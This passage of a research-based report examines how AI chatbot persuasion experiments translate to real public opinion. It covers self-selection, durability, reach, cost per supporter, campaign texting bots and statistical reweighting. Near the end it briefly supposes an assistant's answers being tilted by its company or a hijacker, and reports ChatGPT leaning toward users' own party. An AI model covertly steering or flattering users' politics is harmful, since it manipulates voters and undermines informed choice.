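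Among Democrats and Republicans, 31% said they would choose their own side's news programme, 12% the opposing side's and 56% entertainment. Participants in the free-choice group made their choice a few minutes later, and 83% of those who had named their own side's programme kept to it, compared with 78% for the opposing side's and 91% for entertainment.

The table shows how favourably people in the assigned groups felt towards what they had watched, on a scale from 0 to 1.

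| Said they would choose | Assigned own-side news | Assigned opposing news | Assigned entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-side news | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Opposing news | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Entertainment | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

People who preferred entertainment disliked both political programmes, even the one that matched their own views. The bounds support this for people who would actually have chosen entertainment, though they reacted only slightly to news from their own side.

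In the table, even people who said they preferred opposing news seem to have liked it less than entertainment, but over a fifth of them chose something else when they could. The bounds for people who really would have watched opposing news are centred on zero, so they don't show that this group liked it less.

Own-side news also made people more likely to say they would discuss the programme with a friend. Among people who had said they would choose own-side news, the share rose from 42% after entertainment to 74% after own-side news. Among people who preferred entertainment, it rose from 56% to 66%. An ordinary experiment would have averaged these into an increase of about 16 percentage points, which describes neither group well. The bounds show a large effect among people who would choose own-side news, but they include zero for people who would choose entertainment.

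These outcomes are feelings about television and plans to talk about it, not changes of opinion on energy policy. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, used the same kind of design to study political polarisation. They concluded that partisan media could polarise people who would not otherwise have watched it, but that media from the opposing side reduced existing polarisation between audiences. People who avoid political messages may therefore not be immune to them, and an AI that reached unwilling people could still change some minds.

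### Measuring how willing people are

Srinivasan objects that the results of choice experiments depend heavily on the alternative. More people will choose to talk with an AI if the alternative is a blank screen than if it is a funny video. Suppose 10% of people are keen on the conversation and move by 6 points, and another 30% are lukewarm and move by 2. If the alternative attracts everyone except the keen people, the average effect among people who choose the conversation is 6 points. If the alternative is dull, the lukewarm people choose the conversation too, and the average effect falls to (10 × 6 + 30 × 2) / 40 = 3 points, even though the conversation is the same.

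Srinivasan's solution is to ask participants for the smallest payment they would accept to watch an advertisement. The researcher then draws a payment at random. People who asked for no more than this amount receive it and enter the experiment, and the rest do not take part. Asking for more can't increase the payment and may forfeit it, so participants do best by answering honestly. Their answers place every participant on a scale of willingness, and Srinivasan calculates that comparing more and less willing people this way takes a third as many participants as the choice design.

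He tested the method on Prolific in September 2025 with two real advertisements about gun control and a control video about texting while driving. Of 883 people recruited, 823 asked for a low enough payment to take part. The advertisement against gun control reduced support for it by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, with similar effects among more and less willing viewers. The advertisement in favour did not clearly change support, but it led the most willing third to rank gun laws 0.33 places higher among five issues (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.66), compared with no change among the least willing third.

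The second result is weak evidence that willingness matters. The interval for the most willing group barely excludes zero, and the gap between the most and least willing groups is even less certain because it includes the error in both estimates. The method also leaves out anyone who asked for too much money, and they are the people most important to include in a study of refusal. Srinivasan also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that choices made in a study predict choices outside it.

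The participants in his experiment are also a good example of sympathetic raters. They already favoured gun control (support averaged 5.7 out of 7 in the control group), and they described the advertisement for it as persuasive much more often than the one against it. But only the advertisement against it clearly changed their support for gun control.

### Getting the partner you asked for

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants in total. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant. One study, with 250 people, ended there. In the other two, a computer randomly assigned people to an AI or human partner regardless of their choice, and told them which kind they had. They then exchanged text messages with that partner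 for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive. The analysis of these conversations covers 944 people.

Between 63% and 76% of participants in each study chose the AI. Among them, those who got the AI rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than those who got a human. Among participants who chose a human, the AI was rated significantly higher only on satisfaction, by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 points among those who chose the AI.

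A model acting as judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI, so the difference was apparently in how people received them. The experiment can't show whether that difference arose because people who choose AI are a different kind of audience or because people are pleased to get what they asked for. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people enjoyed an option more when they had chosen it, even if the choice was trivial or illusory. If the same is true of AI conversations, the three-group design's assumption that choosing does not alter the outcome would be false.

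Choices also changed after the conversation. Of the people who had talked with the AI, 70.1% said they would prefer an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. The gap appeared among both people who had originally chosen the AI and those who had chosen a human.

Most of this gap seems to come from people who talked with a human and liked it more than they expected, rather than from the AI winning people over. About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had originally chosen it, and that share barely rose afterward. Among people assigned to a human, about 62% had originally chosen the AI, and this fell to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently.

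A fourth study, run with OpenAI, gives clearer evidence that talking with AI can create a preference for it. Participants talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days on randomly assigned topics. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, but did not rise among those assigned impersonal ones. The results cover 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Most of the others did not complete the daily tasks or surveys, so the results describe people willing to talk with a chatbot for a month.

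This matters for persuasion because the share of people who choose to talk with an AI may change. If using chatbots makes people more willing to use them again, a value of *a* measured this year could soon be too low.

The ratings themselves don't apply to political persuasion. Participants rated how a conversation felt, and nobody measured whether it changed their opinions. The AI was also trying to comfort them about a topic they had chosen, whereas a campaign's chatbot argues for a position they may reject.

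### Who would refuse a campaign's chatbot

In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about political conversations, using Prolific with quotas for age, gender and party. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

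Willingness to take part averaged 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, a little below the midpoint. It did not differ significantly between campaigns that used a chatbot and those that used a person. The estimated gaps were 0.02 and −0.03 points, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction. In both countries, willingness was about 0.2 points lower when the campaign aimed to persuade, although the drop in the United States could have been chance.

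In both countries, people still rated the chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than a human campaigner, thought worse of the organisation behind it, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. A campaign might therefore get as many first conversations with an AI as with volunteers but find people harder to reach the next time.

The average also hides differences in who would refuse. In the United States, the more risky people thought AI was, the less willing they were to talk with a chatbot rather than a person. The differences were small: someone who rated the risk at 7 out of 7 was roughly 0.3 points less willing to talk with the chatbot, and someone who rated it at 3 was roughly 0.3 points more willing. The British results showed no clear link with perceived risk, but participants who usually avoided political conversations were relatively more willing to talk with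 a chatbot. An AI might therefore reach some people who would refuse to talk with a canvasser.

None of this gives a value for *a*. Participants rated their interest in a hypothetical conversation, and we can't tell from an average of 3.6 out of 7 how many would accept a real one. The television experiment showed that people don't always choose what they said they would, even minutes later. The participants had also all agreed to take a paid survey. Every campaign in the study opposed their views, so the results don't show how people would respond to a chatbot from their own side.

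If people refuse to talk with an AI mainly because they distrust AI, those who choose to talk should be persuaded more than those who refuse, because participants who trusted AI changed their views more in both the election and the conspiracy experiments. Assigned conversations would then understate the average effect of a voluntary one. But if people refuse mainly because they oppose the campaign, those who choose to talk will mostly be its supporters, whose views have less room to shift toward it, and assigned conversations would overstate the effect.

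## From the effect of one conversation to a shift in public opinion

People have to come across a campaign's chatbot before they can agree to or refuse a conversation with it. Chen and colleagues use a two-step account of persuasion from the political scientist John Zaller (1992), in which a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. They object that research on AI persuasion has concentrated on the second step, because a paid survey delivers the message to every participant. For public opinion to shift, a new view also has to last until it matters, for instance until election day.

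### Three numbers to multiply

A first approximation is

population-wide shift = share reached × effect among those reached × share that lasts

Suppose 2% of an electorate talks with an AI, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of that change remains on election day. Average opinion shifts by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. If the 10 points came from volunteers who respond twice as strongly as the people the campaign reaches, the true shift is 0.04 points. If the 10 points is accurate but the campaign reaches 0.2% of voters instead of 2%, the shift is 0.008 points. A wrong guess about reach can easily throw the forecast off by more than a sympathetic sample does.

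The formula uses the average effect among people the message reaches, who may respond differently from both the study's participants and the population. It leaves out people who later persuade their friends, and rival campaigns that win back some of the people who were persuaded.

Researchers often measure the first two numbers together. Suppose a campaign picks 20,000 voters and texts a random half of them an invitation to chat with its AI. Of the 10,000 it texts, 200 have a conversation, which raises their support for the candidate by 5 points, and the other 9,800 ignore the text. Average support among all 10,000 is 200 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.1 points higher than among the voters who got no text. This is the intention-to-treat effect of the invitation. If the campaign texts a fifth of the electorate, the shift across the whole electorate is a fifth of that, or 0.02 points, before any of the effect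 fades.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points, a survey would need responses from about 1.25 million voters, assuming the same standard deviation of 20 points as in earlier examples. A paid survey where everybody has the conversation needs only about 500 people for the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect. This helps explain why there are so many survey experiments on AI persuasion and so few field experiments.

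### How much of the effect lasts

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on Prolific with 10,417 people in total. The first, in December 2024, was about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Participants either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The model's instructions were based on materials for training canvassers to talk with voters. It told some participants it was an AI and others it was human, which made no detectable difference.

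The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained.

The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and across the three issues it did slightly worse on a five-point scale. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the research has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with the same main findings.

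The table compares how much of the AI's effect lasted in this study and in two of the British ones.

| Study and measure | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time between | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, average agreement with three related policies (1–5) | 0.363 | 0.206 | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, percentage supporting the college policy | About 13 | About 5 | Five weeks | About 38% |
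| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o (0–100) | 8.8 | 3.2 | One month | 36% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts (0–100) | 12.9 | 1.9 | Five to ten months | 15% |

The first two rows describe the same conversations. Part of the difference between them may come from counting supporters. Someone who moves back from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" drops out of the count but loses only one step on the scale. A vote forecast depends more on the count, because a voter has to pick a side.

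According to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*, David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election experiments, said that around half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. In the first British experiment, only 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Assuming that between a third and a half of the effect lasts a month would roughly fit most of these results, but a forecaster should assume much less if the election is half a year away.

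Chen and colleagues' later figures describe only the 3,412 people, about two-thirds of those who started, who answered the second survey.

### Advertising for conversations

To learn how hard it is to get people talking, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first invited people to chat with an AI and offered no payment. It cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement.

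The second advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one statement and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two. If those 73 conversations had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points found in the survey, support for the policy among everyone who saw the advertisement rose by 0.009 × 5, or about 0.04 points.

Even that is probably too high. On Prolific, the typical participant in the first experiment took four turns and wrote nearly 100 words, while 29 of the 102 people from Meta stopped after one statement. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from the two sources and found that their Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage with the chatbot. They mention this only in passing and don't estimate its effect on their results, but it is rare direct evidence that paid participants are more receptive than people recruited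 elsewhere. The people from Meta had also chosen to click, so the gap between Prolific and the public could be even larger.

The sponsor may also have helped, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations that recruit for surveys. A political party might get fewer than 73 conversations from 8,253 people.

### What a persuaded voter costs

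Chen and colleagues used these results to estimate that a chatbot could gain one lasting supporter for $48–74, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. They call these supporters "votes", though they measured support for a policy, not how anyone voted. Hedrih gives almost the same figures for the published version.

The chatbot figures are the cost of a conversation divided by its effect. A conversation on Prolific cost about $2.39, including the participant's fee, and one through the unpaid Meta advertisement cost $3.68. At 5 extra supporters per 100 conversations, each extra supporter cost $48 on Prolific and $74 through the unpaid advertisement. Through the paid Meta advertisement, the cost was $53 if every conversation with at least one statement counts, but over $70 if only the 73 longer ones do.

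For video, Chen and colleagues started with the same 5-point effect and a cost of 5 cents per view, based on what campaigns paid in 2024. They then reduced the effect because their participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

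The published comparison uses 1% for video and 100% for the chatbot. Chen and colleagues defend the 1% by arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and choosing assumptions that favour the chatbot is a reasonable way to find out how large a threat it could be. However, the two prices then look directly comparable, although they rest on different assumptions. The table gives both prices under the same assumption.

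| Share of the survey effect that remains in real life | Cost per supporter, video | Cost per supporter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

In every row, the chatbot costs about 50 to 75 times as much as the video, because a conversation costs that much more than a view and both have the same effect in the survey.

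But a discount for YouTube videos may be too harsh for chatbots. Much of it presumably covers people who look at their phone or leave the room while the advertisement plays, whereas someone typing replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention. People who ignore the invitation to chat also already make each conversation more expensive, so applying the full 14% could count the same indifference twice. Some discount is still needed, because conversations outside a survey may be shorter and people may trust a campaign less than a scientist. Hedrih suggests that people may see an AI as more neutral in a scientific study.

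If the experts' median for video is right, the original conclusion fails whatever discount is applied to the chatbot. Even with no discount, a chatbot costs $48 per supporter, nearly seven times the $7 for video. The chatbot is cheaper only if the true figure for video is close to the experts' most pessimistic answer.

Even with better models, gaining supporters by chatbot would be more expensive than gaining them by video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three of the same researchers, found that later models were more persuasive than campaign videos. On immigration, conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video that an earlier study had tested. The AI was about 1.5 times as persuasive on the first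 issue and 2.3 times on the second. With those advantages, and the same costs of finding an audience, a supporter gained by chatbot would still cost 20 to 50 times as much as one gained by video.

Scale is also a difficulty. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000, if its conversations worked as well as those in the survey. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 supporters under the 1% assumption and 294,000 under the 14% assumption.

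### What happens in real campaigns

Chen and colleagues are pessimistic about real-life persuasion partly because of a 2018 article by the political scientists Joshua Kalla, a member of their team, and David Broockman. Its title, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, summarises their conclusion from 49 field experiments. Those experiments predate today's chatbots. They also concern general elections, in which many voters have a party they usually support, so persuasion on an unfamiliar policy might be easier.

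Campaigns have since begun to use chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that several campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections texted voters using an AI that continued the conversation if a voter replied. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts, slightly more than the Meta advertisement produced. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7 per 100 texts.

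These figures are far below what voters' own answers might suggest. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, respondents' average willingness to talk with a campaign was near the midpoint of the scale, even though every campaign opposed their views. Real campaigns also contact their own supporters, so if anything, people should be more willing to talk with them.

If each of Vector's conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect per text would be about 0.06 points, though the true figure could be higher or lower. The firm says that 10–20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, compared with about seven minutes in most experiments. But people who spend an hour with a candidate's chatbot may be lonely, curious or already enthusiastic, and a count of conversations doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind. To find out, the firm would have to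 leave a random group of voters untexted and survey both that group and the voters it texted.

A chatbot can also help a campaign without persuading anyone. The company that supplies some of these campaigns scores each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that staff know whom to contact again. Parsi himself called voters who had scored low. Any votes he won that way would be partly due to the chatbot, but experiments on persuasive conversations would not measure them.

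An experiment from the California Institute of Technology comes closer to the conditions of a real election, though it too took place inside a survey. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They tested *prebunking*, or warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. Most participants were assigned to a chatbot and a tenth to an article with the same content. Some received the warning, while the control group received AI-written material on a related subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles containing rumours about voter fraud or errors in the voter rolls.

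The warning immediately reduced belief in the rumours, and the reduction persisted when 4,385 of the participants answered another survey after the election. The warning also increased trust in the election before the vote, but Linegar and colleagues did not find an increase of the same size once people knew who had won.

The main results count everyone assigned to a message, including people who barely looked at it. When Linegar and colleagues restricted the analysis to participants who had engaged with the material, the effects were stronger. These stronger figures are less suitable for predicting what would happen if an election office sent the warning to every voter, since most voters would have less reason to read it than a paid participant.

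The article reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only a tenth of participants were assigned to articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. But an organisation trying to reach millions of people might reasonably prefer the article, which costs less and doesn't require anyone to type a reply.

### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

A voter can also ask ChatGPT about the candidates without any campaign's encouragement. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with it.

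Using chatbots for election information was uncommon in 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), an October survey of 5,273 adults, 8% said they were doing so. Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) had reported in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, but the gap could also mean that many people who planned to ask a chatbot never did.

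About 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate elections took part in a Yale University study in October 2026, and 36% of them asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is 11 times the share of adults implied by Pew's survey.

This is partly because Yale recruited only people who used chatbots at least once a week. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, so weekly users make up between a quarter and a half of adults. If 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate, they alone would be 9–18% of all adults, still at least three times the share Pew found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the study itself, which gave people a chatbot and a reason to ask it about the election.

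The answers people get depend heavily on how they ask. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations in which users had shared their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. But before the election, researchers at Princeton University had 160 people send set questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, and ChatGPT named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers. Each question gave a single priority, such as the cost of childcare, and there was no back-and-forth. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that in a repeat with 167 people a week after the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers.

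Neither study measured votes. If, hypothetically, a chatbot's advice changed the vote of one in ten people who asked for it, about 0.3% of adults would vote differently. Some would switch in each direction, so the effect on the result would be smaller.

People who ask chatbots about elections are also younger, on average, than the electorate. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Suppose each group is half the population and a conversation moves the younger people by 4 points and the older people by 2. The shift in the whole population is 0.5 × (0.11 × 4 + 0.04 × 2) = 0.26 points. Multiplying the 7.5% overall reach by the 3-point average effect gives 0.23. This underestimate is small, but it grows when the people who are easiest to reach are also much easier to persuade.

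### Signatures instead of opinions

People who already agree with a cause can still sign, donate or vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI spent about seven minutes encouraging participants to sign one of the petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

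The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence on average.

The AI influenced opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and actions mainly among people who did. A sample with too many supporters would therefore understate the effect on opinions and overstate the effect on actions, as with candidate preference and turnout in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

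Effects on opinions also predicted effects on signing poorly. Of the eight sets of instructions tested in the second experiment, the one that told the AI to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A set that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible.

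Persistence matters less for actions like these, because a signature still counts after the signer loses interest, but reach matters just as much. If Vector's 35,000 conversations had been about a petition and had worked as well as those in the experiments, they would have produced between 4,500 and 6,900 extra signatures from over 3 million texts. The researchers warn that it may be difficult to get so many people to engage outside a paid survey, where participants had agreed to talk and were shown the petition.

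### Why a small average may still matter

There are no recruitment costs if people already use the AI. Half of American adults use chatbots, and 13% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they get news from them. Many others see AI answers without asking for them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025), 65% of adults said they see such summaries at least sometimes. A company that tilted its assistant's answers, or an outsider who gained control of the assistant, wouldn't have to buy advertising to reach these users.

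If a tilt like that made each chatbot user 0.3 percentage points more likely to support a policy, support among all adults would rise by 0.15 points, more than three times the estimated effect of the Meta advertisement on the people who saw it. But most everyday use has nothing to do with politics. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October 2026 and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Readers are also wary of search summaries. Among people who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

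Existing assistants may also push different users in different directions. CITP Blog reported that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when it could use its memory of them, though after the election the lean was small enough to be due to chance. If Democrats and Republicans each moved a point towards their own side, average opinion would stay the same while the parties grew further apart. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users could end up "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

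The effects of repeated conversations could also add up. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Suppose someone has one political conversation a month, each one moves them by 5 points, and 40% of any accumulated change survives until the next. Their total shift is 5 points after the first conversation, 7 after the second and 7.8 after the third, and it levels off at about 8.3 points (5 / (1 − 0.4)). With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it levels off at about 24 points.

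Those totals are based on the twentieth conversation being as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely once a person has heard the main arguments. But the effect may not keep fading at a constant rate. At a loss of 60% a month, about 1% of it would remain after five months, whereas 15% remained after five to ten months in the British comparison with experts. If part of the change is nearly permanent, repeated conversations could shift opinion more than calculated here.

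Small shifts can also decide close elections. In a state with 4 million voters, a gain of 0.04 percentage points is 1,600 people, and if they all switched from the other candidate, the margin would change by 3,200 votes. Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention after talking with the AI. If 1.7% of the voters texted responded, as in Parsi's campaign, between 0.07% and 0.17% of those texted would change their intention, before any of the effect faded. Rand also cautioned that intentions are not votes. A rival campaign could use a chatbot too, and either side might gain more by spending the money on video.

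Finally, an average can hide a large change in a few people. Average opinion rises by 0.6 points whether everyone moves by 0.6 or 2% of people move by 30 and nobody else moves. The second case is more worrying if those people then donate, organise or threaten an election official. If an AI turned one in 10,000 American adults into committed activists, there would be more than 20,000 of them, but a survey the size of Pew's would probably include none of them.

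## Correcting an estimate for who took part

To forecast a shift in public opinion, researchers need to know the effect on the public, but most persuasion evaluations measure the effect on paid volunteers. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) calls better study design the best solution but says it is usually infeasible. Researchers can instead correct the estimate after collecting the data.

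Correcting an estimate requires knowing which traits, called moderators, go with a larger or smaller effect, and how common those traits are in the population. Trust in AI appears to be a moderator, so the earlier example can show how the methods work. In that example, 700 of the 1,000 participants trust AI and move by 5 points, and the other 300 move by 2. The sample effect is 4.1 points, but the population effect is 2.9, because only 30% of the population trusts AI.

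### Matching groups to their population shares

The simplest method is *post-stratification*. Researchers split the sample into groups, estimate the effect within each one, and average the results using the groups' shares of the population:

population effect = sum over groups of (population share × effect in the group) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9

Researchers can get the same answer by weighting each participant by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People who trust AI get a weight of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, and people who don't trust it get 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Each distrustful participant then counts more than five times as much as a trusting one.

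This makes the estimate less precise, because 30% of the participants now carry 70% of the weight. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (700 × 0.43² + 300 × 2.33²) ≈ 568

(The 568 comes from the unrounded weights.) Suppose half of each group is in the control condition and answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Weighting then raises the standard error from 1.26 points to 1.68. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 6.6 for the unweighted estimate of 4.1, and about −0.4 to 6.2 for the weighted estimate of 2.9. The weighted estimate is centred on the right number, but its interval includes zero, so it isn't enough on its own to show that the AI persuaded anybody.

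### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Post-stratification becomes impractical when there are many traits. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education, five levels of trust in AI and three of political involvement make 720 groups. With 1,000 participants, most groups would have two people or fewer, so researchers couldn't compare participants who had the conversation with controls in each group.

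Researchers can instead estimate each person's chance of taking part and weight each participant by the inverse of that chance. If the population in the example is a million adults, 700 of the 300,000 who trust AI took part (0.23%), as did 300 of the 700,000 who don't (0.043%). The inverses, about 429 and 2,333, are the numbers of people each participant in the two groups stands for. Dividing both by 1,000 gives 0.43 and 2.33 again.

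In practice, researchers combine the participants' data with a survey of the population and fit a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts from a person's traits whether they were in the experiment. The estimate is then

population effect = weighted average opinion in the conversation group − weighted average opinion in the control group

Cole and Stuart (2010) used weights of this kind to apply the results of an HIV trial, ACTG 320, to a wider target population. The method makes three assumptions. Among people with the same measured traits, those who take part must respond like those who don't. Every type of person in the population must have some chance of taking part. The model of who takes part must also be right. It would be wrong if, for example, it treated age and distrust separately when people who are both old and distrustful almost never join.

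A placebo test can reveal some failures of weighting. *From sample average treatment effect to population average treatment effect on the treated* (Hartman, Grieve and colleagues, 2015) developed this approach for combining trials with data on a target population. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes the test as checking whether the control group, once weighted, resembles the target population. In a persuasion study, the weighted control group's support for net zero should match the figure from a good national poll that asked the same question. If the control group averages 58 out of 100 and the poll 50, the weights haven't corrected for some difference between the group and the population. A match is only mildly reassuring, since two groups can hold the same opinions and still respond differently to an argument.

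Researchers can rarely compare a weighted estimate with the truth, but *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) uses a case where they can. An American job-training experiment in the late 1980s ran at 16 sites. Huang took the 636 women at the Omaha site and weighted them to resemble the 5,466 women at the other 15 on previous earnings, hourly wage, age, education, marriage and ethnicity. The Omaha estimate of how much access to training raised earnings was $1,110 before weighting and $1,360 after. The actual figure at the other sites was $1,250. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only $30, from $140 too low to $110 too high, though with so few women chance may explain much of both errors.

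### Predicting the effect for the population

Researchers can also leave the sample as it is and model how people respond. They fit one model that predicts a person's final opinion after the conversation and another that predicts it in the control group. For each person in a population survey, they subtract the control prediction from the conversation prediction, then average the differences.

This method can use a trait's full scale instead of cutting it into groups. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100 and the effect is 1 + 0.05 × trust. Participants with an average trust of 62 would move by 4.1 points, and a population with an average of 38 would move by 2.9. The model may give falsely precise predictions for people with trust levels that few participants had. Even if almost no participants have trust below 10, the line predicts an effect of 1.25 points for someone at 5. If the true effect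 on people below 10 is zero and they make up a fifth of the population, the estimate is about 0.25 points too high.

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the predicted effect for the population, then uses the weights to correct the prediction's errors:

population effect = average predicted effect in the population + weighted average error in the conversation group − weighted average error in the control group

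An error here is a participant's actual opinion minus the model's prediction. The table shows what happens in the trust example when the weights, the effect model or both leave out trust.

| Weights | Effect model | Predicted effect | Correction | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include trust | Leaves out trust | 4.1 | −1.2 | 2.9 |
| Leave out trust | Includes trust | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Leave out trust | Leaves out trust | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |

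In the first row, the model predicts 4.1 points for everybody, which is 0.9 too low for people who trust AI and 2.1 too high for the rest. The weighted average of these errors is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 2.1 = −1.2. Researchers need only one of the two models to be right, and they don't need to know which. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, therefore recommend this method whenever possible. They consider the effect model alone suitable when effects vary little between people, especially if very large weights make the other methods imprecise.

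The last row shows the limit. If nobody measured trust, all three methods give 4.1.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the combined approach to ratings of AI systems, where the people who agree to be raters may differ from the people whose judgment matters. It uses a language model's imperfect ratings as the predictions and human ratings to correct them. In persuasion research, simulated participants could in principle supply the predictions. In Doudkin and colleagues' climate experiment, the correction would subtract the 3.6 points by which simulated copies overstated the change in real people. But this would be right for the population only if, after accounting for measured traits, the simulation overstated the change by the same amount among people who weren't in the study.

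### Weighting by age when trust is the problem

Survey companies usually supply weights based on age, sex, education and similar traits. Like quotas, these weights can leave the bias almost unchanged. Suppose 60% of the 1,000 participants are under 50, compared with half of the population, and researchers weight by age alone. The table shows three versions of this panel, each with 700 people in total who trust AI.

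| Trust in AI, participants under 50 | Trust in AI, participants 50 and over | Trust in AI after weighting by age | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 4.10 |
| 80% | 55% | 67.5% | 4.03 |
| 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 4.18 |

The true answer is still 2.9. In the first version, age is unrelated to trust, and the weights lower the effective sample size to 960 without removing any bias. In the second, younger people are more trusting, as one might expect, and the weights remove about 6% of the bias. In the third, the weights slightly increase the bias. The third version is plausible because a 70-year-old who answers surveys on Prolific may be much keener on technology than most 70-year-olds.

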